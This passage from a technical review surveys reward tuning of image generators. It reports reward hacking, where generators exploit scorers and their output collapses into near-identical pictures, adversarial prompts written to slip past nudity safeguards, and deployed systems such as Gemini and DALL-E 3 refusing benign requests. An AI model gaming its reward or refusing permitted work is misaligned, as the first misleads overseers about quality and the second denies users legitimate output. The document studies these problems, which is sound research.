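| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The damage without a penalty is clearest for GenEval and text rendering. Both rewards are rule-based checks that don't measure beauty or sharpness, so quality seems to have fallen because no objective covered it. Adding the penalty lowered the text-rendering score by only 0.01 and returned DeQA almost to its starting value. The aesthetic score stayed slightly below the untuned model's for both rewards. Liu and colleagues also report reward hacking on some prompts even with the penalty.

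Training on one narrow reward also helped with related skills. The T2I-CompBench++ benchmark uses different objects and relationships from those in the training prompts. On this benchmark, the GenEval model's score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.593 to 0.675 for counting. Texture was the only one of the seven categories where the score fell, from 0.734 to 0.724.

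These quality measures overlap with PickScore, which may explain why training on it appears harmless here even without a penalty. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the model trained only on PickScore did worse than the untuned model on GenEval, a rule-based test of how reliably a model follows instructions about objects, counts and positions.

### The loss of variety

Variety is a special case because a reward that scores one image at a time cannot measure it. Suppose a model's best picture of a dog scores 8 and its other good pictures score 7.5. The model averages 8 if it always draws the best one, and less if it also draws the others. Without a restraint, the objective therefore favours repetition, even if every score is accurate.

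Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) reported an early case of lost variety in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names to maximise an aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Their method, DRaFT, differentiates through the scorer to calculate how the picture should change to raise the score, then passes that signal back into the generator, rather than using reinforcement learning. They found it more than 200 times faster than DDPO at maximising the aesthetic score, so it reached extreme scores quickly.

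Two attempted remedies failed. Randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic scorer, even 95% of them, did not prevent the collapse. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could lead to overly stylised pictures. This second remedy was already a weighted sum of two objectives, so adding the missing objective doesn't guarantee a good balance.

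DRaFT stores what it learns in a small set of extra parameters, and multiplying these by a number below 1 moves the model part of the way back to its starting point. Clark and colleagues trained on HPS, used PickScore as the held-out metric, and found this scaling more effective than either a KL penalty or early stopping. Liu and colleagues reported more favourable results for the penalty, but they used a different algorithm and a newer model. They also applied the penalty at every denoising step, whereas Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last one.

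DRaFT also improved prompt fidelity. After training on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. PickScore and HPS both depend on the prompt, so they reward some fidelity along with appearance. But the tuned model sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

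### Other explanations for the damage

Some researchers attribute the problem to the reward model rather than the number of objectives. *CoRe (2026)* shows what can happen when a video generator is trained against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. Consistency of the subject across frames rose slightly, as one would expect if the clips were becoming nearly still. The reward model scored generated clips higher than real ones by an average of 0.12 at the start and 0.24 by the end. To address this, *CoRe* updates the reward model along with the generator.

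Another explanation concerns GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, show the effect with two groups of CLIPScores:

| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | 0.0112 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |
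| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | 0.0011 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |

The differences in the second group are a tenth as large and may be noise in the scorer, yet they produce the same update. Sun and colleagues prove that, for large groups, the division in effect multiplies the true advantage by 1/(σ + ε), where σ is the expected spread of the scores and ε is a small constant. CLIP and HPS tend to give very similar scores to images of the same prompt, so σ is small and the multiplier is large. Much of the training then optimizes tiny score differences that may have nothing to do with quality.

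Their remedy starts from the plain deviation from the group average, Δr, and replaces the advantage with

A = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ)

where γ is a positive constant. A deviation ten times as large now has more than ten times the effect, about 32 times if γ is 0.5. To keep the overall scale stable, they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of that of each prompt's group.

Sun and colleagues compared this method with DanceGRPO, using HPS and CLIPScore together as the reward for both. On FLUX.1 Dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it to 0.67. The two methods differ in both the exponent and the normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by each group's spread. Counting still fell from 0.74 to 0.64 under the new method, compared with 0.52 under DanceGRPO, and on another benchmark's short prompts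 the score for lettering fell from 37.6 to 28.2 under both. Neither HPS nor CLIPScore specifically checks counts or spelling, which is consistent with missing objectives being part of the cause. On long prompts, the new method also scored slightly below the untuned model overall, at 68.3 against 69.2, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a shortage of long prompts in the training data.

*Explore or Converge? (2026)* instead argues that the fundamental cause of reward hacking in diffusion models is applying the same final score to every denoising step. But hacking can occur without this practice or GRPO's division. DRaFT computes no group advantages, and its fastest versions train through only the last denoising step, yet its images still collapsed. Both mechanisms may worsen the damage, but removing them would not add the missing qualities to the reward.

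### Whether a better reward or a stronger penalty is enough

If poor scorers cause much of the damage, a developer might keep the single reward and improve it. *RewardDance* (2025) does this with reward models of up to 26 billion parameters. The reward model compares a new image with a reference image under stated criteria, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the answer "yes, the new one is better". *RewardDance* reports that its large reward models resist hacking, on the evidence that scores stayed varied late in training instead of converging on one high value. Varied scores are good evidence that the generator has not collapsed into making near-identical pictures, but weaker evidence that the scores still track quality, since a generator could produce many different pictures that all exploit the same flaw.

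A better scorer can judge more than one quality. But if it returns one number, as PickScore does, the weighting between those qualities is inside the reward model, where it is harder to inspect.

The strongest evidence for keeping one reward comes from Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score alone, with a limited budget of calls to the scorer, and compared several algorithms that all included a KL penalty. One version of an earlier method, SEIKO, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80, but its ImageReward was −1.69, a sign that the pictures no longer matched their prompts. Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, reached 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14, and its images were more varied. Both methods achieved similar scores on the same reward, so the aesthetic reward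 did not by itself force the loss of fidelity.

SQDF predicts the finished picture from a half-finished one and follows the scorer's gradient from that prediction. It gives less weight to early denoising steps, where the prediction is least reliable. Without this reduction, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost fidelity and variety. Kang and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in SQDF and in versions of DDPO and DRaFT. SQDF offered the better trade-off at most settings, so strengthening the penalty in the older methods did not match it.

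These results suggest that tuning does not always require several explicit objectives. With a suitable algorithm and a well-chosen penalty, training can raise one reward a long way before other qualities suffer much. How far it can go is uncertain, because reward hacking gets worse as training continues. Passaro and colleagues therefore compare methods only at equal reward. Otherwise, a method that had learned less would look safer.

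A penalty also protects only what the original model could already do. Keeping Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium close to its starting point during a PickScore run would preserve its frequent mistakes with counts and positions, and any tendency to produce explicit or violent imagery. None of the experiments above measured harmlessness separately, so a preference reward could have made pictures more sexualised without this showing in the results. To make a generator less harmful than it was at the start, developers need a training signal that measures harm.

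## When drawing what was asked conflicts with avoiding harm

How a harmlessness reward affects prompt fidelity depends on the prompt. For a benign prompt, such as a request for a bowl of fruit, the model can draw exactly what the user wants without risk. For an ambiguous prompt, some faithful pictures are harmless and others are not. For an unsafe prompt, the user is asking for harmful content, so the most faithful picture is harmful.

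Which prompts count as harmful depends on the developer's policy. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a prompt harmful if it is likely to produce an inappropriate image and benign if it carries no meaningful risk in ordinary use. They note that no universal definition exists, because values and cultural norms differ. A prompt's wording can also be misleading. One of their benign prompts asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, and both DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro refused it. Conversely, a prompt that mentions only red paint can produce a picture that looks like bloodshed.

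### How the two rewards act on each kind of prompt

Suppose a user asks for a gory accident scene, the developer has ruled out gore, and the model generates a group of four images. Images A and B show the gore, C shows the same scene without it, and D shows little of what the user asked for.

| Image | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Advantage (fidelity only) | Advantage (harmlessness only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
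| A | 0.9 | 0 | +1.30 | −1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | +0.56 | −1 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | −0.56 | +1 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | −1.30 | +1 |

Training on fidelity alone pushes the model towards A and B, the two images the developer wants to prevent. A more accurate fidelity scorer would not help, because the gore is part of the request. Training on harmlessness alone pushes the model away from A and B, but it rewards C and D equally, although C keeps everything in the request except the gore. A developer who wants a safe version of the scene, and not just any safe picture, therefore needs to measure fidelity even on unsafe prompts.

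On a benign prompt, all four images would be harmless. If the scorer gave every harmless picture the same score, their harmlessness advantages would be zero, and fidelity alone would decide the update. But a classifier that returns probabilities might put the risk at 1% for one bowl of fruit and 2% for another, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would turn that difference into a full-sized advantage.

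In 2023, Clark and colleagues tested an ambiguous prompt with DRaFT, which follows a scorer's gradient instead of using reinforcement learning. Their reward came from a pretrained classifier of NSFW ("not safe for work") images. Given the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits. After tuning, it drew swimsuits laid flat. The prompt does not mention a wearer, so the model became safer on this prompt without becoming less faithful to it. However, its pictures became less varied and less useful to anyone who had a person in mind but did not say so.

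Clark and colleagues describe this result without giving rates. They also do not report what the tuned model drew when a prompt explicitly asked for a person in a swimsuit. If it drew an empty garment there too, the reward would have reduced fidelity to this more specific prompt, even though it did not for the ambiguous one. Clark and colleagues expected developers to combine this kind of tuning with filters on prompts and finished pictures.

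### When quality rewards raise harm

Optimising a scorer of general preference can make pictures more sexual even when the prompt is benign. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested several common scorers by leaving the generator's parameters fixed and adjusting only its starting noise. For each prompt p, they searched for

ε* = the noise ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

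where G is the generator and R the scorer, with an extra term to regularise the noise. This is not reinforcement learning, and it changes one picture at a time without changing the model. But it does show which kinds of picture each scorer favours, and a training run on that scorer would push the model in the same general direction.

The prompts named a person's race and gender and an everyday activity, such as holding a phone. A classifier assigned each picture one of four levels of NSFW content, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above the lowest level, "neutral". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of such pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This threshold is low and may include even mildly suggestive pictures, but a separate measure, the share of the visible person that is bare skin, also rose, by 2.3 times as much for women as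 for men. No prompt described sexual content, so following the prompts more closely cannot explain the increase.

A second test examined whether optimisation changes the apparent race of the person in the picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues first found starting noise that made the generator draw, for instance, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised that noise for each scorer and classified the person's apparent race in the result. Of the pictures that began with a non-White person, 89.2% ended with a White one under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. Pictures that began with a White person overwhelmingly still showed one afterwards. When they minimised the scores instead, non-White people mostly remained non-White, which suggests that the scorers, not the optimisation procedure, caused the change.

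The racial classifier compares CLIP encodings, and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP network, so the two could share some errors. Using the scorers to rate existing pictures provides a check that does not need this classifier. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this with sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the accompanying text was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". Scores for pictures paired with occupations also tracked the real share of women in those jobs. A similar drift appeared when Zhang and colleagues tuned a model for preference alone.

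Evidence on sexual content in tuned models is older and weaker. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, introduced Diffusion-KTO, a preference optimisation method that learns from individual liked and disliked images instead of pairs. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, the public dataset of users' prompts and image choices that was also used to train PickScore. Because Pick-a-Pic contains some NSFW material, they ran a safety checker on images from their tuned model and from Diffusion-DPO, which had learned from the same preferences.

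| Share of images flagged as NSFW | Pick-a-Pic prompts | HPS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Li and colleagues call the increase marginal. It is small in absolute terms, but the flagged share was 23% to 32% higher than the untuned model's. They do not state how many images they checked. If they used 2,500 per model, as in their main comparison of average scores, the one-point rise for Diffusion-KTO would be about 25 images and could be due to chance.

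The figures also combine different kinds of prompt. Pick-a-Pic includes requests for sexual images, and a model that follows prompts better will produce more flagged images for those requests. That increase would reflect the conflict between following the prompt and avoiding harm, whereas an increase on benign prompts would be an unwanted side effect like the one in the PickScore experiment. The HPS prompts are a somewhat better test of the side effect because they had been filtered to remove inappropriate ones, but flagged images rose by only 0.3 points there.

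Later researchers kept using Pick-a-Pic so they could compare their methods with earlier ones. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) gives this reason, warns that the resulting model could generate NSFW content, and recommends filtering the preference data in future applications. Filtering would remove the explicit examples, but it might not remove a subtler preference for attractive or lightly dressed women, since each choice between two such pictures can look harmless on its own.

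Harmful output can have causes other than preference data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares 17 open-weight generators and finds that the newer, more capable ones produce unsafe images more often. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained the same flow model on collections of 100,000 to 8 million pictures, of which 0% to 9.6% were unsafe. The more unsafe pictures the training data contained, the more unsafe pictures the model produced. Comparing an old generator with a new one therefore can't show that reward tuning made the new one worse. To show that, researchers need to test the same model before and after tuning, as Li and colleagues did.

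### When safety tuning lowers fidelity

Safety tuning can make a generator worse at drawing benign prompts, and the usual tests understate the loss. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a range of methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of which uses reinforcement learning. Three of the main ones, DES, Adv-Unlearn and SafeCLIP, leave the denoising network unchanged and retrain the text encoder, which turns a prompt into the numbers that guide denoising. The retrained encoder gives an unsafe prompt an encoding close to that of a safe or neutral one.

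Papers on such methods usually measure the side effects with CLIPScore and with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Neither directly measures whether a picture has the right number of vases or the right colour for a bird's beak. Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA, which turns each prompt into questions about objects, counts, colours and relations. A vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions.

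The safety test used four sets of adversarial prompts, written to get past safeguards, and one set of plain sexual prompts. The attack rate is the share of these prompts that produced an image in which a nudity detector found explicit content.

| Method | What it changes | Attack rate (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 67.6% | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
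| DES | Text encoder | 1.0% | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| Adv-Unlearn | Text encoder | 0.4% | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 38.1% | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| MACE | Other model weights | 7.4% | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| RECE | Other model weights | 18.1% | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SLD | Steering during generation | 59.8% | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| SAGE (Yousaf and colleagues) | Text encoder | 1.2% | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

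DES almost eliminated nudity and lost only one point of CLIPScore, while its FID improved slightly. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and its score on food questions fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Adv-Unlearn had the lowest attack rate, but its TIFA score was 63.1 and its accuracy on counting questions fell from 63.6 to 44.5. These methods also impaired composition on GenEval, though the average here covers only four skills. Yousaf and colleagues left out position and the matching of colours to particular objects because the untuned model was already too poor at them for a useful comparison.

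"Illusion" is a fair word for what FID showed about DES, but somewhat strong for CLIPScore. The damage does show up in CLIPScore, which in these results ranks the safety methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. But its scores are so close together that a reader can easily dismiss a one-point fall as unimportant, even though the same model also gets nearly five more TIFA questions in every hundred wrong.

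#### Why editing the text encoder affects harmless prompts

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to a contraction of the space of encodings. Each prompt's encoding is a list of numbers, which they scale to length one, so it can be thought of as an arrow from a common centre. They measure how widely the arrows for B benign prompts spread out:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖² = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

zᵢ is the encoding of prompt i, and z̄ is the average of all the encodings. The second form follows because every encoding is a vector of length one. S is zero when the vectors all point the same way, since their average then also has length one, and close to one when they point in many directions and largely cancel.

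DES reduced the spread of the prompt encodings to 0.80 times its original value, and Adv-Unlearn reduced it to 0.72 times. Under DES, the categories whose encodings contracted most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86. For food prompts, the spread fell to 0.68 times its original value. Accuracy probably falls because the unchanged denoising network receives less distinct encodings for prompts that call for different pictures.

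To protect benign prompts, the methods typically add a term that penalises changes to each prompt's encoding, but this term treats every prompt separately. Suppose the encodings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 20 degrees apart, and tuning moves each of them 5 degrees towards the other. Each still has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with its old position, so the penalty is tiny. But the angle between them has halved, which removes most of what distinguished two dogs from three.

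Besides contraction, tuning can also change which prompts are neighbours. Yousaf and colleagues listed each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after tuning, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If three of the five neighbours stay the same, the result is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with less overlap lost more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.90.

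#### Restoring the lost distinctions

Their fix, Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization or SAGE, adds two terms to the DES training objective. The first is max(0, S_original − S_tuned), which penalises the model if the spread shrinks but not if it grows. The second penalises any loss of correlation between neighbouring prompts' similarities before and after tuning. Preserving the old relationships could also preserve old associations with nudity. To reduce that risk, they compute the new similarities after adding the encoding of the word "nudity" to each prompt's encoding.

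SAGE raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 75.4, less than a point below the untuned model, while the attack rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlations are, because SAGE changed the geometry of the encodings directly and fidelity recovered. Testing the terms separately showed that some conflict remains. The spread term alone gave a TIFA score of 74.5 and an attack rate of 1.1%. The neighbour term alone raised TIFA to 76.0, almost the original level, but the attack rate was 1.7%.

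Safety therefore did not require most of the fidelity loss in DES. TIFA is measured on benign prompts, where both goals are achievable, and SAGE nearly achieves both. Losing fidelity also doesn't guarantee safety. SafeCLIP lost more fidelity than any other method in the table and still produced nudity on 38.1% of the test prompts. Among the tuned models in the table, only SAGE, DES and Adv-Unlearn are on the Pareto front for attack rate and TIFA. Moving from SAGE to Adv-Unlearn would lower the attack rate by less than one percentage point and TIFA by more than 12 points.

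The mechanism may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Reward tuning often changes only the denoising network, as in Clark and colleagues' work, and in that case the prompts' encodings cannot contract. A safety reward could still damage fidelity, for example if the denoising network learned to leave people out of pictures. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, reports a higher GenEval score after safety training. With either approach, a stable CLIPScore is not enough to show that safety tuning has left prompt fidelity intact.

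### Conflicts between kinds of harm

Harmlessness includes several objectives, and reducing one kind of harm can interfere with reducing another. Xiang, Hong and colleagues studied this in *When Safety Collides* (2026) using SLD, the steering method in the table above, which requires no training. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise once for the user's prompt and once for a list of harmful keywords, and SLD uses the difference to steer the picture away from what the keywords describe. The standard list combines seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content.

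Xiang and colleagues changed the list and measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful pictures.

| Categories to steer away from | Harmful pictures on sexual prompts | Harmful pictures on violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
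| All seven | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from sexual content worked very well on sexual prompts, but steering away from all seven categories left nearly half of the pictures harmful because the directions partly cancel. In a simplified case with two equally strong directions 120 degrees apart, their average is half as strong as either and points 60 degrees away from both, so only a quarter of the original push remains along the direction relevant to the prompt.

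Steering away from hate made results on sexual prompts slightly worse than no steering, by about five percentage points. This is the only case in the table where protection against one harm increased another. On violent prompts, even steering away from the wrong category helped considerably. The evidence that combining categories dilutes protection is therefore stronger than the evidence that safeguards actively cause other harms, which rests here on that one small increase.

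The proposed remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), steers away from one category of harm at each denoising step. It calculates a direction for every category and chooses the one closest to the direction in which the user's prompt is pulling the picture. Adding CASG to SLD lowered the rate of harmful pictures on all four benchmarks, with the largest drop from 25.2% to 9.8%. On benign captions, CLIPScore was 31.4 for the unguided model, 29.2 with SLD alone and 29.4 with SLD and CASG, so CASG recovered little of the fidelity lost with SLD.

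Choosing the category once, from the prompt, worked less well. When GPT-4o did this before generation, the harmful rate on one benchmark rose from SLD's 15.7% to 20.1%, while CASG lowered it to 9.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to prompts that mix several harms and partly to changes in the most relevant category during generation.

These experiments concern steering, so they don't show that a reward for overall harmlessness would fail in the same way. But a developer who trains on one such reward could miss a similar problem, because the average improves if sexual content falls sharply while violent content rises a little. Only separate figures for each category would show the increase.

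### Overcorrection in deployed systems

Google's Gemini app is a well-known case of a reasonable goal damaging prompt fidelity. In February 2024, Google paused the app's generation of pictures of people, three weeks after launching it, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, since users anywhere in the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog.

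This account describes two failures. The tuning for variety did not allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, such as those that specify a person's race or a historical setting. The model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some innocuous requests. The first failure resembles the swimsuit example, but with a more specific prompt. Varying people's appearance does not make images less faithful to a prompt that leaves appearance open, but it contradicts a prompt that specifies it.

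Raghavan writes only that Google "tuned" the feature and does not mention reinforcement learning. The cause could have been training, instructions that the app added to users' prompts, or something else, so the case is evidence about conflicting goals rather than about a particular algorithm.

Cheng and colleagues later measured excessive caution more systematically. They used a language model to write 4,600 benign prompts that sound risky, in nine categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed that more than 92% of those labelled benign were benign. The researchers also wrote harmful counterparts to some of them. They tested Imagen 3, FLUX1.1-Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and two versions of DALL-E 3, one through OpenAI's API and one through the ChatGPT website.

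The systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also refused more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical orderings). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because Cheng and colleagues counted every refusal as a safe response. A system that refused requests at random would therefore look safer the more it refused.

The correlation also doesn't show that safer generators must be less useful, since the tests covered whole products, including their filters. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of benign prompts about private individuals through the API and 88% through the website. Both use the same generator, so such a large gap probably comes more from the surrounding safeguards than from how OpenAI trained it.

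Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the benign prompts to sound less risky. The systems then refused fewer of them, but the new wording often changed the meaning, so a user could receive a picture of something they had not asked for.

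## Adding rewards together and putting them on one scale

A weighted sum turns the scores from several rewards into one number:

R = Σ wₖ·rₖ

Here rₖ is the score from the k-th reward, and wₖ is a weight that the developer sets in advance. The weights have to both put the scores on a common scale and reflect how much each quality matters.

### Two rewards for the four images

In the earlier example, a model makes four images from one prompt. A and B follow the prompt, C and D do not, and D is the most attractive. The table shows two ways to add fidelity to the training reward. The "Total" column is the sum of the two rewards, each with a weight of 1, and the next column is the advantage that GRPO computes from that sum. The last column is the sum of the advantages computed separately for each reward.

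| Image | Fidelity | Aesthetic score | Total | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 | −0.63 | −0.07 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | +0.63 | +1.00 |
| C | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −1.26 | −1.53 |
| D | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | +1.26 | +0.60 |

With the plain sum, D still gets the highest advantage, even though fidelity is now part of the reward. The advantages of the two faithful images cancel out, and so do those of the two unfaithful ones, so the update favours neither pair. This happens because the rewards use different units. Fidelity can differ by at most 1 point between images, while these aesthetic scores span 2.5. Dividing the aesthetic scores by ten would give totals of 1.5, 1.6, 0.55 and 0.75, which would put both faithful images ahead although the images are the same.

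Normalising each reward separately removes this dependence on units. Fidelity has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B get advantages of +1, and C and D get −1. Adding the aesthetic advantages of −1.07, 0, −0.53 and +1.60 gives B the highest total. But D's total is still positive, so training still makes D more likely. D is the most attractive image but an unfaithful one, and rescaling cannot resolve that conflict. To make D less likely, the developer has to give normalised fidelity a weight above 1.6, which is a judgement about how much fidelity matters relative to aesthetics.

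Dividing each reward by its spread also weights the rewards. In this group, it is equivalent to using the raw scores and weighting fidelity 1.87 times (0.935/0.5) as heavily as beauty. But GRPO recomputes the spreads for every prompt, so the relative weights change too.

### Why the reward with the widest spread dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed this separate normalisation for language models and worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward. For rewards that are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

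σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the total. With two such rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, σ is √26, or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The optimiser barely responds to the first reward. Under separate normalisation, both correlations are 1/√2, or 0.71.

Pooling can be even worse when rewards conflict. In the four-image example, the more faithful images tend to be less attractive, and the correlation between fidelity and the pooled advantage is exactly zero. Normalising each reward separately raises it to 0.48, the same as for the aesthetic score.

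Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Plain GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese one and scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy rose to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the separately normalised model's translations above the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for plain GRPO.

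### GDPO and the differences that pooling hides

Liu, Dong and colleagues reached nearly the same method by a different argument in *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA. They point out that adding the rewards together before normalising can give different combinations the same advantage.

Their smallest case has two outputs and two rewards, each of which is either 0 or 1. Suppose the second output earns one reward and the first earns neither. The totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Now suppose the second output earns both rewards. The totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation has doubled to 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. GRPO therefore reinforces a lead on two qualities no more than a lead on one. When each reward is normalised separately, a lead on one gives ±0.71, and a lead on both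 gives twice that, ±1.41. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs. The population version used for the four images would give 1 and 2.)

GDPO then divides the summed advantages by their standard deviation across the whole training batch, so updates do not grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

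In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores, which they use to train image-captioning models. They prove that if the rest of the group stays fixed, plain GRPO gives an output the same advantage for any combination of scores with the same total. Separate normalisation doesn't depend only on that total, but it still produces a single number, so different combinations of scores can still get the same advantage. *GDPO* cites a group of three outputs where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1 as a case where separate normalisation preserves a difference that pooling loses. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but they are opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every output. The same happens with any two rewards whenever all the totals in a group are equal.

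The NVIDIA researchers tested GDPO only on language models, which they trained to call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code. On tool calling, their smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the required format more often with GDPO. On AIME competition mathematics, where they rewarded both correct and short answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO largely avoided the loss of accuracy seen with GRPO, while reducing the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

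*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) later found less benefit from GDPO when training four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. The paper's own method scored higher on average than both at every size. It keeps the weighted sum and changes only the number that GRPO divides it by. In plain GRPO, the square of that divisor is the sum of the rewards' variances and covariances. For the four images, this is 0.25 + 0.875 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.625. Conflict between rewards therefore makes the divisor smaller and the update larger, and the reward with the largest scale affects the divisor most. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale. It still divides every image's weighted sum in a group by the same number, so D would keep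 its lead over B.

### Separate normalisation in image generators

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, applied separate normalisation to an image generator a month before GDPO appeared. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 17,641 prompts that specify a piece of text and its colour, such as a birthday cake topper reading "30 Years Young" in orange. The three rewards were a spelling check, the probability, according to a vision-language model, that the text had the right colour, and PickScore divided by 26.

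Multi-GRPO also changes how the images are generated, so that the steps behind an image no longer all receive the same advantage. It splits each path from noise into three early in the denoising process and splits each branch into two shortly afterwards, so eight starting points produce 48 finished images per training iteration. The algorithm can then evaluate an early step by the average score of all the images that came from it.

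| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text colour | Spelling | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO on the plain sum | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO with larger advantages | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

The plain sum improved spelling and colour but hardly changed PickScore. This fits the analysis of spread, because dividing PickScore by 26 leaves only small differences between images. Multi-GRPO raised PickScore about three times as much as the plain sum did, with a tiny loss in spelling. When Lyu and colleagues added the two changes one at a time, branching alone raised PickScore only modestly, and most of the improvement came with separate normalisation.

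Lyu and colleagues' main version divides the summed advantages by the number of rewards, which is three. Their variant without this division, in the last row of the table, did better on every measure. Its advantages are three times as large, which also makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the rewards. Some of the difference between methods may therefore come from the strength of the updates rather than the balance between rewards.

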